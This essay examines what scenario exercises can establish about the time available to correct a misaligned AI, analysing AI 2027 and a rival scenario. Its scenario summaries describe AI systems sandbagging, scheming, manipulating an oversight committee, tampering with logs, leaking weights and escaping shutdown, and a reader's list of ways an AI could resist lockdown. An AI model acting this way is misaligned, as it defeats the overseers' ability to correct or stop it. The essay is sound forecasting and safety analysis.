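# What scenario exercises can and cannot establish about the time available to correct AI mistakes

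## What a response window is and how exercises depict one

A scenario exercise is a structured way of thinking through a possible future. Some are written as dated stories. In others, participants take roles such as president or head of an AI company and say what they would do. Armed forces have used such methods for about two centuries, and since 2017 researchers have applied them to advanced artificial intelligence. In the AI versions, people often discover that a powerful system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and they have weeks or months to respond.

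The response window is the time between the appearance of usable evidence that an AI system is misaligned and the moment when correcting it stops being possible. Its length matters for policy because a government can prepare a reaction and wait if windows tend to last for months, but needs most precautions in place beforehand if they last for days. If an exercise depicts a window of three months, how informative that is depends on what determined the length.

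### When the window opens and closes

Both ends of the window are hard to date, and people inside it may have no way of seeing it close. The usual concept for the closing end is the point of no return, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* as the day on which people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He argues that this day may fall years before any visible takeover. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, rival developers will soon have their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. The takeover itself might take years, but the outcome is already settled. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may decline gradually over several years, in which case any single closing date is an approximation.

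A response window opens when there is usable evidence, meaning evidence good enough for somebody with the power to act to start acting on it, even if it isn't conclusive. There is little agreement on what qualifies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs, and no clear thresholds in industry safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It adds that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Two competent people reading the same records could easily date the start of the window weeks apart.

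### Time available and time needed

The length of the window is the time available. The time needed is the total time it takes to confirm the evidence, decide what to do, carry out the decision and repair the system. These four parts roughly follow the steps of detection, verification, response and recovery that Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, draws from earlier work on such incidents. Detection opens the window, and verification means confirming the evidence. Gruetzemacher splits response into containing the system and then neutralising the threat, because responders who relax containment before dealing with the threat face the same threat again. For the same reason, the time needed includes repair.

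As an invented example, suppose that 90 days are available. A company takes 30 days to confirm that its system is misaligned, the company and its government take 20 days to decide on a response, engineers take 10 days to carry it out, and the repair takes 60 days.

30 + 20 + 10 + 60 = 120 days needed, against 90 available

The response comes 30 days late, and the window closes with the repair half done.

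This sum assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nothing anyone does changes the closing date. Either assumption can be wrong. If engineers start the repair as soon as they have confirmed the evidence, on day 30, they finish on day 90, just in time. If decision-makers switch the system off on day 60, the shutdown holds, and nobody else is running a similar system, the closing date moves later and the engineers can take as long as they need for the repair.

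Uncertainty complicates the comparison further. If the repair takes either 10 days or 110, with equal probability, and the other invented numbers stay the same, the response succeeds half the time, in 70 days, and fails badly the other half, at 170. The average total is still 120 days, which by itself suggests failure. A single story can show only one of the two outcomes.

Fire engineers make the same kind of comparison when they set the time people need to leave a building against the time until smoke and heat make escape impossible. Their calculations have tended to focus on the walk to the exit, although people often spend longer than that before they start moving. The equivalent delay in an AI incident is the time spent confirming the problem and deciding how to respond. Preparation can shorten this delay. Chatham House, the London policy institute, expects that complete improvisation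 would take too long in an AI crisis and recommends that states keep ready-made tools for particular situations. But Gruetzemacher notes that some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide how to respond. For accidental losses of control, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers, which would let designers decide the response in advance.

### Who decides what happens next

Exercises come in three kinds, and the main difference between them is who determines the next event.

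In a written scenario, the authors produce a dated narrative of one possible future and decide every event in it, including how the people in the story react to bad news. *AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario of this kind, and its authors present it as their best guess.

The other two kinds are tabletop exercises, facilitated sessions in which participants take roles and discuss or decide how to respond to an imagined crisis. In a scripted exercise, the designers fix the later events in advance, so the story continues the same way whatever the participants decide. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran sessions like this for current and former officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a predeveloped crisis in which the second briefing always comes about one imagined week after the first. Some exercises combine scripted events with open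 play. In the more advanced tabletops that FEMA, the US emergency agency, describes in *Exercise Descriptions*, pre-scripted messages alter the scenario, but it also incorporates the players' decisions.

In a free-play game, the players' actions change what happens next. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, written when he chaired the wargaming department of the US Naval War College, adopts the analyst Peter Perla's definition of a war game, in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. Determining what each action leads to is called adjudication. Rubel separates games adjudicated by rules, tables and dice from games adjudicated by umpires' judgment. In umpired games, he explains, the directors may need a certain situation to arise by the next move, so the umpires work backwards to find plausible events that produce it. The game can then be partly scripted even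 if it feels entirely open to the players.

### Inputs and outputs

An input is anything the designers fixed before the exercise, and an output is anything the exercise produced. A designer at CNA, an American defence research organisation, describes the work as building a synthetic universe, with its own time and space, which the players' decisions then change. In that description, the universe is an input as the players first find it, and the changes they make to it are outputs.

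A practical way to tell an exercise's inputs from its outputs is to ask whether different participants could have changed them. In RAND's sessions, the week between the two briefings was an input, because it would have been the same for any group. What the officials argued about and what they asked to know first were outputs, because they depended on who was in the room. A written scenario has no participants, so nearly everything in it is an input. The exception is what its writers learn while writing it, for instance that a step they had taken for granted cannot be made plausible.

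An exercise's inputs are easily mistaken for its outputs, and Rubel gives an example involving response times. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, players on the Blue side had to act very fast on the brink of a war to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small cell of game staff played the national leadership above them and, under pressure from the game's directors, decided quickly and aggressively. The Blue commanders struck first and won an overwhelming victory. The conclusion afterwards was that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel rejects it because the leadership's behaviour had been too unrealistic to support it. The people running the game had determined the speed of the national decision, which is one of the four parts of the time needed.

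Designers of AI games usually also set the pace of technology. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) write that they assumed fairly rapid progress in the game that became Intelligence Rising, partly to make the setting more engaging, and that they tell players about this bias in every debriefing.

### Where the method comes from

Modern wargaming began with the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel, a board game for training officers. The US Navy's games between the world wars contributed a great deal to its later success in the Pacific, according to the Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023). During the Cold War, American planners used games to think about nuclear weapons. Written scenarios have a separate origin, which *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces to Herman Kahn,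 a strategist at RAND, in the 1960s. Shell then made scenario planning famous in business by coming through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. RAND also developed a scripted format called "The Day After . . .", which it used to study nuclear proliferation and then information warfare, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. RAND's AI exercises follow the same pattern. In 2017 Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), joined a three-person role-play about AI futures at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, this gave him the idea for the game of that name.

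Role-play does not suit every question. Avin and colleagues take their criteria from Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy and negotiation, who in 1996 recommended the method for problems whose stakes justify a large investment in understanding decisions and whose complexity defeats standard procedures. He set three conditions:

1. The key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents.
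2. The options open to those agents are ambiguous or poorly known.
3. Many complex organisations may have to work together.

Avin and colleagues add two more, taken from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong: people expect large changes, and the decision makers are in conflict.

Deciding how to respond to the discovery of a misaligned system would meet all five conditions. Companies, governments and rival states would each be reacting to the others, with few precedents from which to work out their options. But how long it takes to correct the system depends mostly on facts about the system and on the state of alignment research, and players can't discover either by negotiating. Much of the time available also depends on facts that negotiation can't reveal. Role-play is therefore a natural way to study how people would decide, which is one part of the response window, but a poor way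 to measure the whole window.

### Four claims an exercise might support

In a hypothetical exercise, a company finds in March that its system is misaligned and loses the ability to correct it in June. People might cite the exercise to support four claims, each of which would need its own kind of evidence.

The least demanding claim is **that the outcome could happen**. It needs a path from the present to the outcome on which every step is credible, and one good exercise can supply that. Rubel calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative," meaning that at best it points to possibilities and to some potential links between cause and effect. Writing the path down tests an idea, and vague ideas often fail that test. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*) argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story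 in which they help. A vivid story can make a weak step seem stronger than it is, so each step needs to be checked separately.

To show that the window would close in June if certain assumptions held, the designers have to state those assumptions and show how the result follows from them. The best evidence comes from changing one assumption, such as the speed of AI research, and seeing whether the window still closes in June. If fixed rules decide the outcome, an analyst can trace it back to its causes, provided that the rules represent reality well. Rubel thinks a game decided by umpires can expose flaws in a plan but cannot show who would win.

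Estimating how often an outcome would happen requires many comparable runs. The Hoover Institution also asks for players who resemble the real decision makers and for scenarios that do not build in the result. Few exercises come close to meeting these conditions. Rubel observes that most war games take place only once, and he describes a classroom game in which a small fleet crushed a larger one through a run of dice rolls with odds of about three in ten thousand. Nobody could tell from that one game how unusual the result was. Pooling different games does not solve the problem. One military organisation gave more weight to findings that recurred across its games, but it was largely recording the comments of senior experts, and the same experts kept taking part. *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007), a blogger's summary of Parson's chapter, reports that he found games unsuitable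 for most experiments because researchers cannot easily repeat them under controlled conditions. Even with a thousand identical runs, the frequency of an outcome in the game would apply to the real world only as far as the game's inputs were right.

An exercise's designers choose its timeline, so real durations have to be estimated from other evidence. Estimating the time available requires measurements of how fast AI systems improve and how early their faults show. The obvious evidence for the time needed is the record of past emergencies, some of which *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) collects. US regulators closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane striking the World Trade Center. Authorities evacuated the town nearest to Chernobyl 36 hours after that accident began, and Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial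 evacuation about 56 hours after the one at Three Mile Island. Singapore began quarantining people within a month of its first recorded SARS case in 2003 and contained the outbreak within 11 weeks. The range, from an hour to 11 weeks, is too wide to justify quoting any one figure for AI. Most of these times also cover only a first protective step, and not anything comparable to repairing a misaligned system.

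An exercise can measure a real duration only when the participants actually do the thing under study. Rubel points out that command and communication in a war game are real even though the war is simulated, so analysts can treat their observations of them much like experimental data. If a group of officials in an exercise needed two days to agree to shut down an AI system, that would be a real observation of how long officials take to agree. The same decision would probably take longer outside an exercise, because players tend to be bolder when no lives are at stake, and they don't have to live with the consequences.

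## AI 2027: how one written scenario sets the length of its window

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an American company develops superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the writing with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. People in the story have roughly three months between the first good evidence that an AI system is working against them and the point when they can no longer do much about it. The authors also published supplements explaining their forecasts and have since answered questions about them, so readers can trace most of those three months to particular choices.

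### From the first warning to the vote

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain competes with a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain's research depends on 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and running at about 50 times human speed. The scenario states outright that Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain trained it mostly by rewarding success at hard tasks and could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Agent-4's goals are to continue its research and gain influence, and it plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of following the company's written rules.

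OpenBrain has only hints of this. Agent-3, the older model that tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, almost as if Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing those tasks badly. Probes, tools for reading a model's internal activity, suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. But probes also raise false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that all of these alarms are false. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models show that the company's methods would not reliably detect or remove scheming. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that Agent-4 is scheming.

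The researchers describe this in an internal memo, and the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until it understands what is going on. The leadership is interested but hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away America's lead, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed, with more safety training and better monitoring. The committee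 then votes, and the reader chooses between two endings.

The response window therefore opens in September, with the memo, and the decision takes about a month. It doesn't open sooner partly because the scenario assumes that in March 2027 OpenBrain's models switch from reasoning in English to reasoning in strings of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

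### What follows from each vote

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. OpenBrain changes the written rules and does a little retraining, which removes the warning signs but leaves the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which OpenBrain deploys internally in November. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans, and it ensures that the committee sees reassuring evidence and nothing that would persuade members to stop. China, by now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' case for misalignment, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the President refuses. By December, Agent-5 is advising senior members of Congress, the Cabinet and the military. *AI 2027* describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

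People could probably still switch Agent-5 off in December if they tried. The government and OpenBrain had agreed in August to have an emergency shutdown system for datacenters. The window closes because the people with the power to act have come to trust and depend on Agent-5, and soon they won't want to act. Nothing visibly terrible happens until mid-2030, when the AI that has replaced Agent-5 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. If the window were dated by the killing, it would be almost three years long. Lifland confirmed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he and his co-authors placed the point of no return in late 2027 and had no strong view about how long the AI would then wait.

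In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain delays shutting Agent-4 down and first locks the memory that its copies share, so they have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can read and check for lies. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. The team then isolates frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and asks each the same questions about its past research. The versions can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another. The answers reveal that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to understand the internal workings of AI systems and had hidden its discoveries to use them on its successor. OpenBrain now has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

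The repair takes longer. Also in October, OpenBrain trains Safer-1, which is misaligned too but reasons in readable English, so it can't plot without people noticing. It speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and by December China has caught up. By January 2028 the researchers have used Safer-1 as a test bed to produce Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-4, a superintelligence, follows in April. Some of the team beg for more time before letting it continue, because they wouldn't be able to discover a mistake until too late, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain goes ahead.

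In AI 2027, about four months pass between the memo in September and an aligned model in January. In the race ending, the window closes by about the end of December, so the repair would have come slightly too late without the October vote. That vote extends the window because OpenBrain stops Agent-4 before Agent-5 exists. The repair is also quick only because AI systems do most of the work. AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would have needed many years to do it alone. If AI sped up capabilities research but helped much less with alignment, the same vote would provide far too little time.

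### Where the months come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide the period after the automation of coding into steps between four milestones:

- **Superhuman coder:** does the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** does the same for the whole job of the best human AI researcher.
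- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** is vastly better at AI research than the best human.
- **Superintelligence:** is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

AI 2027 estimates the length of each step by first estimating how long human researchers would take to reach the next milestone with no help from AI and no increase in computing power. It then divides that time by an estimate of how many times faster the research would go with AI. The speed-up grows as the AI improves, so a simulation raises it gradually from one milestone's value to the next.

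| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Model's median date (80% range) | Speed-up from AI | Years humans alone would need for the next step (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
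| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | – |

The step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher shows how nineteen years become a few months. Dividing by the speed-up at the start and then by the speed-up at the end gives the two extremes:

19 years ÷ 25 = about 9 months

19 years ÷ 250 = about 4 weeks

The simulation's answer falls between them, with median dates four months apart.

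The results depend on two estimates, and both are largely guesses. For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, in which case the step would take no time. They gave a 25% chance that it would only need new training exercises, which might take people two years. In the remaining cases it would need much more computing power or a scientific advance, and either might take about five years. Coding would go about 100 times faster at this stage, but they put the overall speed-up at only 5 times because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Their simulation gave a median of 0.3 years for the step, while four forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave 0.55 years.

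The range for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work, which effectively means that nobody knows how much work it would take. The top of the range for superintelligence is exaggerated, because the model doesn't allow for any increase in the computing power used for training. Even so, in a note added in December 2025, the authors acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they think is unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

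The story also moves faster than the model. Its superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before the model's median date. The story has four months between the superhuman researcher and superintelligence, while the model's median dates for the two are nine months apart. The gap between medians is only a rough guide to the time between the two events, but the difference matters because this is when people discover the problem and have to respond.

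The mismatch probably arose from the order in which the authors worked. Lifland told AXRP that they made the timeline and takeoff forecasts fairly late, when changing the story's dates would have been a lot of work, so they didn't make many changes. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but the two forecasts mainly explained the reasoning behind dates the authors had already chosen. The story's timing is therefore mostly an assumption, and the model offers limited independent support for it.

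The starting year is also an input. When the work began in 2024, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of AI at this level by 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was around 2031. The authors kept 2027 because they still considered it about the most likely single year. The choice affects the length of the window as well as its date. Lifland thinks early automation of coding would suggest that progress needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared, so the remaining steps would probably be quick too. A scenario set in 2035 would therefore probably have had a longer window.

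The time available in AI 2027 also depends on how far China is behind. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. It steals the weights of Agent-2, the files that contain the trained model, in February 2027, and by August it is two months behind. The gap determines how long OpenBrain could pause without losing its lead, and opponents of a pause cite it in September and again before the committee in October. If the theft had failed, OpenBrain might have been able to pause for several months and stay ahead.

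AI 2027 has no comparable model of the time needed for repair. When asked how the team decided that alignment would fail, Lifland said that failure was probably the team's median view at the start, and that he himself was confused about the chances of success. The team discussed at a whiteboard what goals each AI would have at each point in the story. Lifland has since worked on a very simple model in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment and how well its leaders make decisions, but he doubts that it would be much use without a better way to predict how training affects an AI's goals.

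### Five times faster or slower

AI 2027 places the superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 and superintelligence in December, four months (about 122 days) later. The authors describe the pace of progress through 2027 as roughly their median guess, and think it could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower.

122 days ÷ 5 = about 24 days

4 months × 5 = 20 months

AI 2027 does not include this calculation, which assumes that the scenario's factor of five for the whole year's progress applies evenly to these four months.

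In the scenario, the memo, the leak, the founding of the committee and its vote take from September into October. At the fast end of the range, AI would improve five times faster, but political hearings and committees would not speed up to match, so the vote might well come after superintelligence. At the slow end, the committee could vote to continue, see more evidence, change its mind several times and still have a year left.

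A slower pace wouldn't necessarily let OpenBrain pause for longer, though. If DeepCent were still two months behind, OpenBrain would still lose its lead after stopping for two months. But DeepCent could do less with a lead, because two months of slow progress is a much smaller advantage than two months of progress at the story's pace. People would have more time to study Agent-4 while continuing to use it, and less reason to fear stopping.

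The factor of five is also narrow compared with the spread in AI 2027's own model, whose 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence begins in June 2027, three months before the date of the memo in the story. It is reasonable to conclude that the window might last anywhere from weeks to years, and that the story's three months are one draw from that range.

### How the authors wrote the hopeful ending

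The authors started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular result. They finished the race ending first, then wrote another branch from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to show a more hopeful ending. That branch went through several versions.

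The authors wrote the race ending by asking what was most plausible, but for the slowdown ending they assumed that humans would remain in control and asked what would most likely have led there. That second question has an answer however unlikely success is, so the slowdown's good outcome is no evidence that slowing down for a few months would work. The ending can still show what success might have required, such as a committee willing to stop and a technique that made the AI's thoughts readable.

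The two endings diverge when two of the ten committee members vote differently after hearing the same arguments. The authors attribute the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, but the public is just as angry before the race vote. The authors thought the race more likely, though a 6–4 split makes the two outcomes look about equally likely. Lifland told AXRP that a second ending was included partly out of worry that a single one would make the authors seem more confident than they were.

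Lifland also described a failure that may be the most informative result of the writing. For a while the authors tried to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months were too short to solve alignment. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because a long slowdown required geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to believe. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether humanity gets luckier than it should in the published version, Lifland agreed. The failure depends on the authors' inputs, though, because they were looking for a long pause in a world where they had already put China two months behind and made both governments distrustful. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the same group proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040.

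### Would Agent-4 have let itself be locked down?

Soon after publication, a reader objected in an online discussion that Agent-4 would not have let OpenBrain restrict it. Agent-4 is much smarter than the models that monitor it, and it runs the company's cybersecurity, so it seems odd that it would wait while a committee debated its future and then let engineers lock its memory.

Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had considered it before publication but left the story unchanged because he saw a few ways it could still make sense. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but less good at corporate politics. The committee might act before Agent-4 learned of the decision. Escaping or hacking the datacenters during the debate would have been very risky for Agent-4. In the race ending, Agent-4 did talk its way out of trouble, so the objection could count as an argument that the slowdown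 ending was less plausible.

The reader replied that doing nothing was also risky for Agent-4 if the committee had a significant chance of voting to slow down. Agent-4 could have hidden a back door in the company's network to use after a shutdown, or leaked embarrassing facts about employees and committee members who wanted to slow down. It could also have let a competitor steal its weights and blamed the difficulty of defending against hackers. The reader also doubted that anyone could plan, program and test a memory lock without the system in charge of security detecting it. Kokotajlo agreed that these strategies were plausible, though he wasn't sure all were low-risk. He said none of them had come up in the group's games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He thought the reader's objection was the best the authors had received so far.

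If the reader is right, the window in *AI 2027* is shorter than it looks. The last good moment to act might be when OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its security, before the researchers write their memo. The evidence would then arrive after the window had closed, and the October vote would decide very little. Kokotajlo's answers show that the lockdown could succeed, but a story in which it fails would be at least as easy to defend. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes this assumption.

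### How well the authors' defence holds up

AI 2027 argues that claims about the future are often too vague to be useful. It therefore tries to be concrete and quantitative, while acknowledging that this means describing only one of many possible futures. It says that writing out a whole story helped its authors notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed, and that public predictions let people check years later who was right. It also points out that the story drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technical side.

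Concreteness did help, as the failed search for a longer slowdown and the argument about the memory lock show. That argument could hardly have taken place if AI 2027 had said only that OpenBrain "regained control". But Lifland acknowledges that every added detail makes the story as a whole less likely, and he recalls giving the particular goals that the AI develops a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Details also become hard to change. As publication approached, the authors could see that several American companies might be level with one another, but they left OpenBrain well ahead because a change would have affected the whole story. Closer competition could have lengthened or shortened the window. Lifland thinks it might make the race worse, but would also make the public more likely to see AI systems nearly as capable as the ones inside the companies.

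It is useful that people can score AI 2027's predictions, but so far this helps little in judging the length of its window. AI 2027 considers its forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The discovery that Agent-4 is misaligned comes in the less certain part. Even if every prediction for 2025 and 2026 came true, that would be little evidence of whether a company would notice a misaligned system in time or how long a committee would take to vote. AI 2027 also cites the successes of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, including its predictions of chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million, but none of them concerns how quickly people respond to a warning.

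The exercises and reviewers can catch a step that no expert would believe, but they are less good at finding what everyone involved has overlooked. About 25 games produced none of the moves for Agent-4 that one reader suggested in a comment. Reviewers of a draft also start from its dates, and they can object to a bad scene much more easily than they can say that four months should have been fourteen, especially if nobody has good evidence for either.

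### The dispute over the forecasting models

The main technical criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It concerned the timelines model, which forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The model was based on the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. According to METR, time horizons had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. *AI 2027* said the trend might continue to speed up.

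Much of the dispute is about the curve they used for this, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In a simplified example, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last. Then an infinite number of doublings fits into a limited time:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

If the length of task an AI can do first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 90% as long as the last, the AI can do tasks of any length after 40 months. At 80% this happens after 20 months, and at 95% it happens after 80 months. A small change in this percentage moves the date by years, and past data isn't enough to determine which percentage is right.

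*The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another modeller, agrees that the forecasters had not justified this curve. The modeller had already set the chance of such growth to roughly zero when trying the code, but still defends using imperfect models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* is more sympathetic to the forecasters. It welcomes the substance of the criticism but argues that titotal demands too close a fit with past data in several places.

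Lifland defends the curve by arguing that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length, so the time horizon must become infinite. He also thinks that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. In the original model, he gave this kind of growth a 45% weight, steady doubling another 45%, and slower growth 10%. He chose the figure of 90% because it seemed roughly reasonable. When Filan suggested that somebody with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and get 2045 instead of 2027, Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters agree on a better trend.

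The authors accepted part of the criticism and changed the model. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) acknowledges that Lifland's first revision dealt with some of the objections but maintains that most still stand. Lifland thinks titotal made some good points about the model but was too dismissive of this sort of work. In a written reply, he argued that publishing even a flawed model is worthwhile because it shows where the estimates come from and lets other people criticise and improve them, and the exchange supports his argument.

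He has also admitted an error that made progress look too fast. In the original timelines model, software improved twice as fast if AI made researchers twice as productive. But the easiest improvements come first, so later ones need more research. In December 2025 the group replaced both models. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it modeled less help from AI before that point.

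That correction concerns when the story starts, and affects the length of the window only indirectly, through the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. The old takeoff model didn't contain the same error, because its human-only estimates already allowed for research getting harder and it compared people with AI at the same stage. Lifland considers the human-only estimates the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask experts about them. Kokotajlo had ideas about some of the figures, and Lifland roughly extended them to the rest.

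The replacement model frames the question in a way that gives researchers a better chance of answering it. In its simplest version, better software gives AI better research taste, meaning judgment about which experiments to run, and better taste leads to better software. Two numbers, M and beta, determine whether this loop speeds up. M is how many factors of ten the company's research effort grows by with each tenfold improvement in software efficiency. Beta is how many factors of ten its accumulated research must grow by to produce the next tenfold improvement. If M is larger than beta, each improvement comes sooner than the last and takeoff can be very fast. If M is smaller, improvement by this route slows down.

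The group estimates M partly from surveys about how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than typical ones, and beta from the history of AI progress. Both estimates remain very uncertain. In the interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from full coding automation to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance that it would take about ten years or more. The coding milestone in the new model is easier to reach than the one in the old model, so his forecast isn't directly comparable with the nine months between the two events in the story.

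## Rival scenarios and what comparing them reveals

Rewriting a scenario with a few assumptions changed can show which ones its response window depends on. If the window in *AI 2027* stayed at about three months after the writers added more companies, the number of companies would probably matter little. Few authors have done this to study the window's length, but several later scenarios come close enough for a useful comparison.

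### An Agent-4 that resists

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from the AI Futures Project, keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but makes two main changes. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start 2027 only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights the attempt to shut it down.

In this version, four intensive-care patients have died by the summer because a NeuroMorph model removed a safety check from hospital software to make it run faster. The company's researchers find that the model had identified the risk and didn't mention it. When OpenBrain's researchers circulate their memo about Agent-4 at the end of September, the public and the government are more willing to listen.

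But Agent-4 has prepared for discovery. It does much of OpenBrain's security work, and it uses that position to let Chinese hackers steal its weights and to hide the theft. At DeepCent, it allies with the company's own misaligned model. This takes about two weeks at most, and it happens before the President has ordered an investigation.

In the investigation, Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, spend a week testing each other, using hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to design. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the human experts can only conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. In late October the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway.

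The order comes about as quickly as the committee's vote in *AI 2027*, which was in time, but it is too late here because Agent-4 is also running in China. Before the Chinese government freezes those copies, Agent-4 sends its weights to computers around the world. In early November it releases them to everyone, and more than a dozen countries start using it. Without anyone in Washington knowing, the last chance to contain Agent-4 had passed in early October, two or three weeks before the order.

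People still keep some control of their future, because Elara-3 is aligned and the United States backs it with computing power. By December, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally give themselves only a 10% chance of taking over. They offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for three-quarters of the rest of the universe, and Elara-3 agrees. In *AI 2027*, people lose everything if they fail to stop Agent-4, but with several developers, they can fail to correct one system and still have another on their side.

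It is hard to tell how much of this results from the two main changes, because the lead author also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI better at persuasion. Agent-4's escape clearly results from its decision to resist. The partial rescue could result from the extra companies, the easier alignment or the more competent government. The lead author thinks having more companies makes it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment, but acknowledges that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. A version with the same three companies and the harder alignment of *AI 2027* would help separate these causes.

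Kokotajlo finds the story a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, although he says similar things happen quite often in the group's games. He now concedes that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. A reader doubted the new scenario's politics and expected the public to forget four hospital deaths after a day of headlines. In that case, the President might never have ordered the shutdown.

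### Five futures from nine yes-or-no questions

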